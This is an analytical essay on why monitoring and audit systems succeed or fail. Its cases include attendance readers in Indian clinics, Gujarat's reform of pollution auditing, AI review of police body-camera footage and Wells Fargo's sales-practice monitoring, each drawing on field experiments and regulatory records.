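During surprise visits, medical staff were present 37 percent of the time in centers without the readers and 5.5 percentage points more often in centers with them, a 15 percent increase. The increase came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, whose attendance rose by 18 percent, largely because they arrived earlier in the morning. Doctors' attendance didn't measurably change.

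Patients may have benefited. In a survey of nearly 800 women who had recently given birth, 17.7 percent of babies in areas without readers weighed less than 2,500 grams, and the share was 4.6 percentage points lower in areas with them. This evidence is fairly weak because the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, the data come largely from mothers' reports, and the gain in weight is larger than other studies have found from iron supplements, the only improvement in prenatal care that the survey clearly detected.

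The same survey also found that women in the monitored areas paid more for their deliveries and knew less about the benefits the state owed them. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that staff made up for the burden of monitoring by charging patients extra and keeping some of their benefits. If so, a tool aimed at one kind of misconduct encouraged another, which is a reasonable objection to it.

The state hardly ever used the data to punish anyone. To deduct a day of earned leave from an absent employee, a supervisor had to send a written notice, wait for a reply, use up the employee's casual leave, send a second notice, wait again, and then get the deduction through two other offices. In the three months before the final survey, 7 percent of doctors in charge of monitored centers had issued a first notice, compared with 9 percent in the other centers.

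Exemptions appeared here too, although the state had tried to limit them. Each month, doctors could have five exempt days, staff nurses two and everyone else three. The doctor approved all of these, including his own. Extra days needed approval from a sub-district health officer. The state repeatedly told these officers that approval should be rare, but they approved almost every request.

Making the exemptions visible didn't help either. The officers entered them into a system that the state could easily inspect. The state health director berated the officers over attendance in three video conferences. They apologized and promised to act, but attendance didn't change. An officer who enforced the rules would have faced complaints from staff and done nothing for his career.

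The state's own commitment was also weak, for understandable reasons. A fifth of the centers had a vacant doctor's post, and private practice was drawing doctors to the cities. While designing the program, the state had raised the doctors' exemptions from three days to five. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna 2014), an earlier version of the study, describes an "implicit deal" in which governments short of money tolerate truancy and private practice to keep staff at rural posts.

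The experiment partly supports the fear of losing staff. Monitored doctors and nurses were less satisfied with several aspects of their jobs. New nurses, technicians and pharmacists were less likely to join monitored centers, which ended up with about 3 percent fewer of them. Doctors didn't leave at a higher rate, but this is weak evidence against that fear because nobody was penalizing them.

The data were also too poor for automatic penalties. The equipment worked in only two thirds of the surprise checks. In 43 percent of the cases where visitors found someone at work, that person had not scanned a thumb all day. Docking leave for every missing scan would have punished many people who had come to work. Staff would presumably have scanned more carefully with their leave at stake, but the state would have needed to fix the equipment first.

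Karnataka had planned to extend the readers to every center if they worked. After seeing the results, senior officials ended the pilot, saying that nobody at any political or bureaucratic level was able and willing to enforce the penalties.

### Why cameras worked for teachers

Seva Mandir had more success with its own staff. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2012) describes how the charity put cameras in randomly chosen village schools and paid the teachers according to the attendance the cameras recorded. Absence fell by 21 percentage points and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The first published results, in *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna 2005), put teacher absence at 42 percent in ordinary schools and 22 percent in schools with cameras.

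The obvious explanation is that a formula set the teachers' pay, while supervisors decided whether to penalize the nurses. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network behind several of these experiments, reaches the same conclusion and warns against giving supervisors any discretion over incentives. The timing in Udaipur supports this explanation, since attendance fell as exemptions replaced deductions, while the nurses, the machines and the employer stayed the same.

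But the settings also differed in ways that nobody had randomized. Seva Mandir wanted the teachers in school, ran the cameras and paid the salaries, whereas in Udaipur the district head wanted the nurses at work, the charity recorded their attendance, and the health administration paid them. I doubt that a pay formula would have survived there, because officials who disliked the penalties would have had to apply it. A charity can also rewrite its employees' contracts fairly easily, but Karnataka's leave rules covered every civil servant in the state, and changing them for one program was close to impossible.

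The jobs also differ, because a village teacher works in one room while a nurse has real work outside the clinic. A rule with no exemptions would penalize her for vaccinating children. That is a good reason to allow some discretion, but it doesn't explain why exemptions grew on Mondays, which the district had deliberately cleared of outside work.

Bargaining power probably explains why Karnataka's doctors got away with more than its nurses. Almost all the nursing students interviewed preferred government jobs, while most of the medical students preferred the private sector. Bargaining power explains less about Udaipur, where the staff whom officials excused were nurses.

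The evidence favors taking the power to grant exemptions away from the people who have to deal with the staff's complaints, but it can't show that a formula alone would be enough. In Karnataka, monitoring also had some effect without penalties. Nurses and other lower-level staff came to work 7 percentage points more often, perhaps because they expected penalties or disliked being seen to arrive late. That gain was about a third of the gain from the teachers' cameras, and it seemed to shrink as the pilot wound down.

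### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The weak point in the clinics was the official who acted on the findings, but in the western state of Gujarat, pollution audits produced false findings. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts that farmers there sued the state in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid itself.

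As safeguards, the court had barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and made false reports grounds for losing their license. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

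*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution board, that tested an alternative. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid it 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, which the researchers called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings.

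In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that looked plausible and wouldn't attract attention.

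Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't hired it. Much of the dishonesty therefore came from letting plants hire their own auditors, not just from which auditors each system attracted. A plant or regulator that only looked for auditors of good character would have missed this.

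Plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollution. The drop was clear only for water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been chance. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

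The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. This fits how the pollution board enforced the rules. When its own inspectors measured pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. As in the clinics, better information changed behavior mainly where somebody was likely to act on it.

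### Why the parts can't be told apart

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The researchers had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to take the measurements would have to invent them.

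Two comparisons give some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels that auditors reported under it jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other plants under that system. Neither comparison was randomized, and something else could have changed at the same time.

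The effects of who chooses the auditor and who pays are even harder to separate, because the same party usually does both. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which suggests that payment matters. The question of payment comes up again with the outside evaluators of AI companies. Even if payment matters, the Gujarat results don't show that a central fund would be enough if companies could still choose who examined them.

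### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat's reform lasted best among those in these experiments that depended on a government, though only part of it survived. The pollution board's leaders approved the new system in 2012 and got the court's permission in 2015. Since then, auditors have received a fixed fee and software has assigned them to plants at random, so neither they nor the board's staff can influence who audits whom.

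The board did not adopt the back-checks, however. As of 2019, its own officials were still reviewing the audit reports, without sending anyone to repeat the measurements on site. A former official told 3ie, which had funded the experiment, that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the others for later. No official gave a reason for leaving out the back-checks. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have influenced the decision.

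Whatever the reason, leaving out back-checks could be a serious weakness. An auditor no longer needs to please a plant to be hired again, but a plant can still offer it money for a clean report, and without back-checks no one is likely to find out. Auditors also can't be paid for accuracy without something to compare their readings with. We can't tell from the experiment how well the reduced version works, because every plant in the new system was subject to back-checks.

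Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on adopting versions of the scheme, but as of 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance. They had no existing auditors to build on and no court order to back them. In Gujarat, farmers, campaigners, journalists and judges had been pressing the board about pollution for years. Udaipur's health officials faced no such pressure, because most of the villagers who might have complained about absent nurses had already turned to private healers.

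## AI review of police body-camera footage

Police body cameras produce a huge record of how officers behave, and people watch very little of it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), who used to direct analytics at the New York Police Department, writes in *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* that the department was recording about two years of video every week in 2019. An hour of video takes at least an hour to review, so supervisors only sample it. In *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*, Adams, a former police officer who now studies policing, told Asher that a busy sergeant who has to check five videos will probably avoid the six-hour standoff and pick easier ones.

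Truleo usually says that departments review less than 1 percent of their footage. This seems to be a guess. In early 2023 the company put the figure at under 0.01 percent in Axios' *Chicago company Truleo uses AI to scan police bodycam footage* (2023). Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, put it at "often under 5%" in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*

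Truleo's software analyzes only the audio. It transcribes the speech, separates the officer's voice from everyone else's, and labels what the officer says with categories such as threat, insult, profanity or explanation. It also tries to detect events such as frisks and uses of force. Then it scores the encounter for professionalism and lists "risk events" for a supervisor to watch. Officers can look up their own scores, and those who score well get a congratulatory email.

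The software makes evidence of misconduct much easier to find, though it creates hardly any new evidence because the video already exists. In Arlen's model, making evidence easier to find is enough to make a department worse off. The software also makes it harder for a department to claim it didn't know about misconduct. "Chiefs should stop pretending they don't know what's on the videos," Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, told Open Vallejo.

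### Three departments that stopped

In Vallejo, the union filed a grievance in January 2022 over the city's "unilateral implementation" of the software. Chief Shawny Williams offered formal talks, but the opposition continued. In May, Ta, who ran the program as deputy chief, told Truleo that the union was "not fond of the idea". Starting in September, he did not answer the company's emails for more than a month. The email about unreviewed flags came next, followed by his promotion and the cancellation, all within about five weeks.

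Open Vallejo based its account of those events on records. The claim that Ta cancelled because the software was revealing bad behavior comes from Truleo's private messages to a lawyer who was suing the city. Tassone wouldn't discuss the messages, and said on the record only that the city had given in to union pressure. Truleo had just lost a customer and had a stake in how the cancellation was explained.

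Seattle's police department had been testing Truleo since 2021 and liked it. On January 15, 2023, it renewed the contract for two years at $400,000, according to Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*. Eight days later, an officer driving 74 mph in a 25 mph zone struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old graduate student. The department sent Daniel Auderer, the vice president of the police union, to check whether the driver was impaired. Auderer then phoned the union's president, Mike Solan. Auderer's body camera recorded him laughing and saying that Kandula "had limited value". He later said he had been mocking how lawyers argue over settlements.

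On January 30, a news story about Truleo mentioned that Seattle used it, and on February 3, a second story focused on Seattle. Solan complained to the police chief in person. He said the department ended the contract the same day. The official cancellation came on February 7, according to records.

The software could have flagged the call, but no published record shows that it did. Open Vallejo (2023) reported that the software puts a risk label on videos containing certain words, such as "dead", which Auderer used. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) states that Truleo had flagged the incident, but the two more detailed accounts, by Open Vallejo and Carter, credit a department employee who came across the recording at work. The department's lawyer referred the matter to the city's police oversight office in August, six months after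 the cancellation.

The department told Open Vallejo that it had cancelled because of reactions to the news coverage. To Carter, it cited labor concerns and an apparent lack of interest from the city council, which had earlier refused to fund the software. These explanations are compatible, but the council's apparent lack of interest didn't last. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* reported that the council set aside $250,000 for Truleo the following November, and that the department still hadn't gone back to it in 2024.

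Aurora, Colorado, was under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, after the state's attorney general found a pattern of racially biased policing. In March 2023 the city's lawyers persuaded the council that Truleo's software would help the police comply sooner, according to ProPublica. The interim chief, Art Acevedo, had been an adviser to Truleo, though he said he had given up his investment before taking the job.

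Acevedo left in January 2024, and in March the city let the one-year, $250,000 contract lapse. A city spokesman cited "concerns about its functionality" and inaccurate transcripts, according to the Denver Post's *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024). Inaccurate transcripts would be a good reason to stop, but the spokesman gave no error rates and declined to say more. Aurora resembles Vallejo in that the chief who had brought in the software was gone. Tassone said he would return only under a long-term arrangement with the attorney general. New Jersey already had a similar arrangement in Paterson, where the attorney general's office had taken over the police and decided to hire Truleo, according to Truleo's *Paterson Police Department First in New Jersey to Deploy Body Camera Analytics* (2023).

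### What the trials measured

Aurora dropped the software five months before the first results came out from an experiment that included its officers. Researchers had randomly assigned 220 officers in Aurora and 180 in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina, to three groups. One group got no feedback, another could look up its own scores, and the third heard about its scores from supervisors.

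Unprofessional incidents in Aurora, such as insults and threats, fell by 48 percent among officers who checked their own scores and by 67 percent among those who heard from supervisors, according to an early summary that the Denver Post obtained. These figures compare officers with their own earlier behavior, and it isn't clear from the summary whether the control group changed too. In Richland County, highly professional encounters rose by 82 percent. An encounter counted as highly professional only if the officer used appropriate language and also explained actions such as a frisk before taking them.

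The final paper, *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026), appeared in *Criminology* in May 2026 and describes the findings as "mixed but positive". Substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora, while highly professional encounters increased in Richland County. Adams and colleagues think the effects differed because Aurora was under outside oversight and Richland County was not. That's plausible, but a comparison of two agencies can't establish it. Aurora's officers were also less open to the tool, according to The Daily Gamecock (2024), and Richland County's deputies may have used less bad language to begin with.

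Adams told Asher that feedback involving supervisors did more to reduce bad behavior, while feedback sent straight to officers did more to encourage explanations. If the Aurora figures hold up against the control group, a department could promise that only the officer would see the scores and still keep about 70 percent of the reduction. A union might accept that limit. But the department would be unable to identify officers who ignore their scores, and they may be the ones it most needs to find.

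A smaller trial in Arizona was less encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned officers in the Apache Junction and Casa Grande police departments, which have just under 100 officers between them, to work with or without Truleo for six months. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers with Truleo were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few officers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

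Use of force did fall significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. Researchers make these corrections because testing many outcomes will produce a few apparent effects by chance. Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, discloses that it has also funded Truleo.

The result on force matters despite its weak statistics because it doesn't depend on Truleo's scoring. These trials define professionalism as whatever the software counts as professional. Adams told NHPR that officers earn points for explanations longer than 25 words, and that some admitted tailoring their behavior to the formula. The scores can still encourage good conduct, since an officer who explains a frisk to improve his score has still explained it. But he can also raise his score by padding his sentences,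 or by leaving the camera off when he expects to lose his temper.

A separate study, *Artificial intelligence in police research*, found that an AI program's measures correlated with those of trained human observers. That suggests such measures can track something real, but not that they still will once officers try to raise their scores. The best-known figure in Truleo's favor, a 36 percent drop in uses of force in Alameda, California, comes from the company's own case study.

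### Objections to the software

Solan told Axios that the department had used Truleo since 2021 without informing officers, and that this was a change in working conditions it should have negotiated (*Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers*, 2023). When the NYPD began a Truleo pilot in October 2023, its largest police union heard about it from a reporter, according to Gothamist's *The NYPD is using AI to analyze body camera footage*. The union's president said he had serious questions about officers' privacy and the fairness of discipline.

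Tassone replies that nothing officers say on camera is private, and that his employers on Wall Street monitored all his emails. This is a reasonable answer about privacy, but it doesn't address bargaining. Software that scores every shift can affect discipline and promotion, which are what unions exist to negotiate. Keeping the software secret also defeats much of its purpose, because it can't motivate officers to behave better if they don't know about it.

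In Vallejo, the police union's president, Michael Nichelini, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't against transparency. He thought the city wanted the software to discipline officers and was using it to avoid dealing with poor pay, understaffing and bad leadership. Chiefs do sometimes buy software instead of fixing such problems, but low pay is a weak reason not to check whether officers threaten people.

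Civilians have a stronger privacy claim than officers do. Cameras record people during arrests and in their own homes, and software that makes the recordings searchable could help police investigate those people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington raised this concern in Seattle, and the New York group S.T.O.P. (2023) warned that Truleo turns an accountability tool into mass surveillance. Solan made the same argument about civilians, but it also served his own interests. The ACLU had no officers to protect, and it later called the cancellation troubling too.

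Truleo says that it anonymizes everyone except the officer and can remove names and addresses, but it did not answer when Gothamist asked whether it would definitely do so in New York. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* proposes that lawmakers require these privacy measures and ban the use of the software for surveillance. Another legal evaluation, *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, also calls for independent testing and democratic approval before deployment, and argues that the footage should belong to the public. None of these rules would make the software worse at finding officer misconduct, unlike Philadelphia's ban on discipline from spot checks.

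The software's accuracy is harder to assess because neither Vallejo nor Aurora published a test, though Vallejo's officers complained about inaccuracy and Aurora gave it as the reason for stopping. The software also doesn't analyze tone, so it can flag a joke or miss a threat that an officer words politely. These errors are tolerable if a supervisor watches the video before acting, but it would be unfair for the score alone to affect an officer's career.

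### Whether bargaining first would have helped

Tassone has said that Vallejo and Seattle cancelled because they never sat down with their unions to explain the benefits. There is little evidence for this. Alameda has kept the software and released some findings, but its chief, Nishant Joshi, credits the software's usefulness, and the reporting on Alameda doesn't describe any negotiations with the union. Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, which has 14 officers and a chief who loves police technology, has also kept it.

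Around 30 departments were using Truleo in 2024. If most of them also skipped talks with the union, skipping them can't explain why a few departments dropped the software. No public list shows which departments bargained. A chief who bargains successfully probably also gets on well with the union, and that relationship could be what saves the contract. Tassone's explanation also favors his product, since it attributes the cancellations to how departments introduced it.

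Bargaining with the unions first still seems sensible because it would remove their best argument, but it might also produce a weaker tool. Tassone told ProPublica that most departments keep the findings secret partly because of union pressure, so some contracts may survive because the tools pose little threat to officers.

### Applying the tests to Seattle and Vallejo

The first of the four tests for telling self-protection from a sound objection is whether the department dropped the tool after it produced findings. Seattle cancelled Truleo 15 days after the call, which looks bad, but also four days after the second news story. The union says it hadn't known about the software before the press coverage. If Solan first learned of it that week, he would probably have complained then even if the call had never taken place. Cancelling Truleo didn't delete the video, but it made it less likely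 that anyone would find it.

It is unclear whether Auderer realized in January that he had recorded himself. Carter reports that at the end of the clip Auderer appears to notice the camera and turns it off, but Auderer told the oversight office that he hadn't known of the recording. Even if he had known, nothing public shows that he told Solan, or that the chief knew about the call when he heard Solan's complaint.

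Months before its grievance over Truleo, Vallejo's police union tried to stop the city from bringing in an interim police auditor, also arguing that the city hadn't consulted it properly. The city never put its plan for an independent auditor into effect. The union may care about consultation, or it may oppose all oversight and object to the lack of consultation because that is the easiest argument to make.

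The test of whether leaders exempt themselves is not very informative here, because the software mainly monitors patrol officers. It might be more informative in New York, where everyone in uniform wears a camera except those ranked deputy inspector or higher.

In Vallejo, opposition continued after Williams offered talks, which counts somewhat against the union. But he had already brought in the software when he made the offer, and a union can negotiate in good faith and still say no. In Seattle, Solan said he wasn't opposed to Truleo itself and wanted to settle its use in the contract. The department could have tested that claim by negotiating but apparently never did. When the council later offered money, the department didn't take up the software again, so lack of funding wasn't the main obstacle.

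Solan, the other party on the recorded call, pressed for the cancellation but couldn't order it himself. According to Tassone, the department's chief of operations did that. In Vallejo, Ta made the decision himself, and the flags left unreviewed during his tenure could have embarrassed him even if none of them were about him.

Union pressure explains both cancellations fairly well without a cover-up. A cover-up is still possible, particularly in Vallejo, where no outsider has seen what the unreviewed flags contained. Truleo's logs could show whether the software flagged the Seattle call and whether anyone opened the flag.

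### New York since 2025

The NYPD planned to track about 1,000 of its roughly 36,000 officers in its Truleo pilot. By February 2026 it had published neither results nor a decision on a permanent contract, according to Chohlas-Wood, and the pilot was missing from the city's inventory of algorithmic tools. Sergeants still review a sample of footage each month, according to the NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), a policy updated that February.

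A much more revealing use of AI came from outside the department. In 2013 a federal court found the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed a monitor. In 2021 the court approved a study of the camera footage by researchers affiliated with Stanford, and the current monitor submitted the results in April 2026 (Denerstein 2026, *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*). The researchers used 2,858 encounters that retired judges and the monitor's team had already assessed to train models to tell, from the words alone, whether officers had detained someone or only talked to a person who was free to leave.

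Officers must report every stop, but manual audits in recent years have found that they fail to report 27 to 41 percent, according to Vital City's *Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage*, by members of the research team. The AI models could distinguish unreported stops from genuine low-level encounters 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A model with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the encounters it flags, because unreported stops are rare among encounters that officers record as low-level. The judges found them in about 3 percent. Suppose a model is right 73 percent of the time, both when there was an unreported stop and when there wasn't. Out of 1,000 such encounters, it would flag 22 of the 30 unreported stops and wrongly flag about 262 other encounters. Only one flag in 13 would be correct, which is too few to justify disciplining an officer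 on the basis of a flag.

Using the model to choose which videos to watch is much better than picking at random, which finds one unreported stop in 33 videos. Auditors can do better still by starting with the encounters the model rates most suspicious. In the monitor's audit sample, watching the top quarter would have found more than half of the unreported stops.

The researchers found little or no racial gap in how lawful the officers' language appeared in reported stops. In unreported stops, the models' estimated probability that the stop was unconstitutional was 16 to 26 percent higher for Black and Hispanic people. An audit based on the department's own stop reports would have missed this gap.

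Rob Voigt, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that police departments have little incentive to ask pointed questions about racial bias. In this study, the court approved the questions, which the department did not choose. The monitor has direct access to the video, and the results went into the public court record. A new chief couldn't have cancelled the study the way Ta cancelled Truleo.

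It was only a study, though, and regular use would probably run into the problem that made the attendance machines in India fail. The NYPD Monitor's *Monitors 2025 End of Year Report* (2026) found that supervisors routinely approve stops, frisks and searches as lawful when they aren't, and that training without discipline has been ineffective. Even with better flags, those same supervisors could still approve the flagged stops.

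## Internal audit and sales monitoring at Wells Fargo

Unlike Vallejo's police chief, who cancelled an oversight tool, the American bank Wells Fargo kept one running except for a pause of about seven months. But it investigated so few of the people the tool flagged that the tool had little effect. This account comes from the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* issued against five former executives in January 2020 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks.

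Wells Fargo set sales goals for its branch staff and raised them every year from 2002 to 2013. Managers could check each person's progress daily, and staff who fell short could lose their jobs. Many met the goals by opening accounts and ordering cards that customers hadn't asked for. PwC, a consultancy working for the bank, found about 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016. The number of employees who took part is much less clear. The charges give a figure of hundreds of thousands over 14 years, which is an extrapolation, while the OCC's final decision in 2025 gives only "thousands".

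### Three people a month

Until about 2012, the bank caught this kind of cheating only when a customer or an employee reported it. Then a team inside the retail division began searching the bank's data for a few warning signs. The main one was "simulated funding", in which an employee briefly moves a customer's money into a new account to make the account look real. The team didn't search for unauthorized debit or credit cards.

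In 2013 the team looked for employees who had done this with at least 50 accounts in five months, or with more than a tenth of the accounts they opened over four months. The bank fired about 35 people as a result. Some of them talked to the *Los Angeles Times*, which published two articles about the bank's sales culture that fall. In December the division paused the monitoring, and according to the OCC it did so to limit the number of firings.

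The monitoring resumed around July 2014, and the team now referred employees for investigation only if they were at the 99.99th percentile of suspicious activity. The team lowered this threshold to the 99.95th percentile in April 2015 and kept it there until October 2016.

In a staff of 100,000, these thresholds would catch

$$100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10 \quad \text{and} \quad 100{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 50$$

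people. That is about the size of the retail division, whose leaders said that firing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year meant losing 1 to 2 percent of its staff. But the bank caught even fewer, because it ranked only the employees who showed the warning sign, about 30,000 a month. The first threshold therefore produced three investigations a month and the second about 15. James Strother, the bank's former general counsel, called these numbers "stunning" in his testimony.

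A percentile threshold also catches the same number of people however much cheating there is. If everyone had cheated twice as often, the ranking would have stayed the same and the bank would still have investigated three people a month. The old threshold of 50 accounts would have produced more cases as cheating spread. An employee was also fairly safe as long as a few colleagues cheated more than he did. At three investigations a month, someone who showed the warning sign all year had about a one in 800 chance of being investigated. By contrast, the bank's head of investigations testified that a boss was almost certain to know if an employee missed her sales goals.

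A high threshold can be reasonable, because no bank could investigate 30,000 employees every month, and some of them had presumably done nothing wrong, since some customers do open an account and change their minds the next day. But Wells Fargo already handled thousands of sales misconduct cases a year, and three more a month would barely have added to the work. To check for false alarms, it could have investigated 100 of the flagged employees at random and estimated what share of the flags were real. The OCC argues that the bank didn't want to find more cheating, because that would have meant more firings and made it harder to blame a few bad employees.

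The bank still got credit for having the tool. In September 2016 its chief executive, John Stumpf, told a Senate committee that the team analyzed data "specifically for the purpose of rooting out sales practice violations." He later testified that he would have expected anyone who knew about the thresholds to warn him before he made that statement. Wells Fargo came close to what Arlen and Kraakman's model predicts is best for an organization, which is that people believe it is monitoring when it barely is.

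Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail division's risk officer, disputes the OCC's account. She told American Banker (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*) that Wells Fargo was no different from other banks and in some cases better at finding misconduct. It fired 5,300 people for sales misconduct over five years, which she notes is less than one per branch per year. This is a weak defense, because the number of people a bank fires depends on how hard it looks for misconduct. She may be right that other banks had the same problem, but that would not make it less serious at Wells Fargo.

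### What the board heard

After the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015, the retail division had to explain itself to the board's risk committee. The division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her team wrote a memo with help from the bank's lawyers. In it, they blamed deliberate misconduct, on the grounds that only a "small percentage" of staff had engaged in "outlier behavior". They did not explain that they counted only employees above the 99.95th or 99.99th percentile as outliers. Thresholds that high produce a tiny share of outliers no matter how many employees cheat.

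The memo also reported that the bank had fired 230 people in connection with its review. A year earlier, division leaders had told a committee of senior managers about the 1,000 to 2,000 annual firings. Stumpf had told Tolstedt that the directors wanted to know how many people the bank had fired and how many products it had sold without consent, but the final memo left out this information. According to American Banker, the OCC alleged that Russ Anderson had pushed to delete information about firings. Stumpf agreed under oath that the memo misled the board, "whether intentionally or not".

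The board's independent directors then hired a law firm to investigate, and published a report in 2017. The OCC quotes the report's finding that the sales goals were still at an "unachievable level" after the division lowered them in 2013 and 2014. The report also shows that the bank was avoiding conspicuous firings long before it had any monitoring. In 2002, nearly all the employees at a Colorado branch took part in a scheme that included issuing debit cards without customers' consent. The bank's insurance required it to fire dishonest employees, which would have removed most of the branch's staff, so the bank got the insurer to make an exception.

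The directors had their own reasons to say that managers had withheld information from them. Any of them could have read the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013 and asked how many employees had been fired. But the evidence about the memo doesn't depend on their word, because the division gave the same memo to the OCC, and in 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

### What internal audit did

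The board also got information from the bank's internal audit department. Banks usually describe their controls as three lines of defense. The business units manage the risks they create, a separate risk department oversees them, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. David Julian, the chief auditor at Wells Fargo, led a department of about 1,100 people. Paul McLinko, who reported to him, ran the audits of the retail division.

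Julian and McLinko had plenty of warnings. In 2011 the bank's investigators told auditors that some of the division's controls amounted to "the fox guarding the hen house." In July 2012 the head of investigations wrote to them both that the data showed a "very negative trend" and that Russ Anderson was playing it down to executives. From 2014 a risk committee that included Julian almost always listed sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks.

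The auditors gave the division's controls on sales integrity their top rating, "effective", in December 2013, the same month the division paused the monitoring. In 2014 they audited telephone and online sales but not account opening in branches, where the cheating took place. They planned an audit of account opening for 2015 that would cover sales practices in the branches, but in October they removed sales practices from it. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that no other audit planned from 2014 to 2016 would have covered the problem directly.

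McLinko approved that change a few months after the OCC had criticized the bank's audit coverage of sales practices. The bank had promised to develop a comprehensive approach and named him as one of the executives responsible. In November 2015 and February 2016, Julian's reports to the board's audit committee still described the audit as covering "account opening and sales practices". Julian testified that he didn't learn of the change until March. That month, his department rated the controls on account opening "effective".

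Like the exempt days in Udaipur, this left the official system intact. The audit appeared in the plan, took place and produced a rating. To find out what was missing, the committee would have had to compare the audit's scope with what it had been promised.

### The case against the auditors

In January 2025 the OCC fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million after finding that both had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and to warn the board adequately. It also found that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the division he audited (OCC, 2025). In 2016 he told Tolstedt that it was rare to find a business leader who took risk management as seriously as she did. He also asked Russ Anderson not to mention audit and "risk culture" together if she raised the subject with regulators.

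The two men argued that they had met the professional standards for internal auditors. Julian said he had followed the problem by reviewing the division's own reports ("business monitoring"), which he called normal practice while the division was changing its controls. The OCC replied that such monitoring can't show whether a control works, as McLinko had testified, and that auditors who wait for controls to stop changing may never test them. That seems right, especially since the risk had been near the top of the bank's own list for years.

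McLinko also said that the senior managers under him planned and carried out the audits, and his expert witness said McLinko could rely on Julian to decide what to tell the board. The OCC pointed out that, if both were right, McLinko was responsible for almost nothing.

Julian has a better argument about the OCC's conduct. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he accused the agency of targeting him to hide its poor supervision of the bank. In May 2015 an OCC examiner had written that management was the problem, and that the agency was trying to "pin the tail" on the wrong donkey by focusing on audit. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had been too slow to act. Julian says the administrative judge, who heard the case within the agency's system, refused to admit evidence about what the OCC had known.

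This complaint about fairness is serious, and the examiner was probably right that Tolstedt's division deserved more of the blame, but that doesn't show that the auditors did their jobs. When the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say his department had tested for this kind of activity in the retail division, but "I don't think we did."

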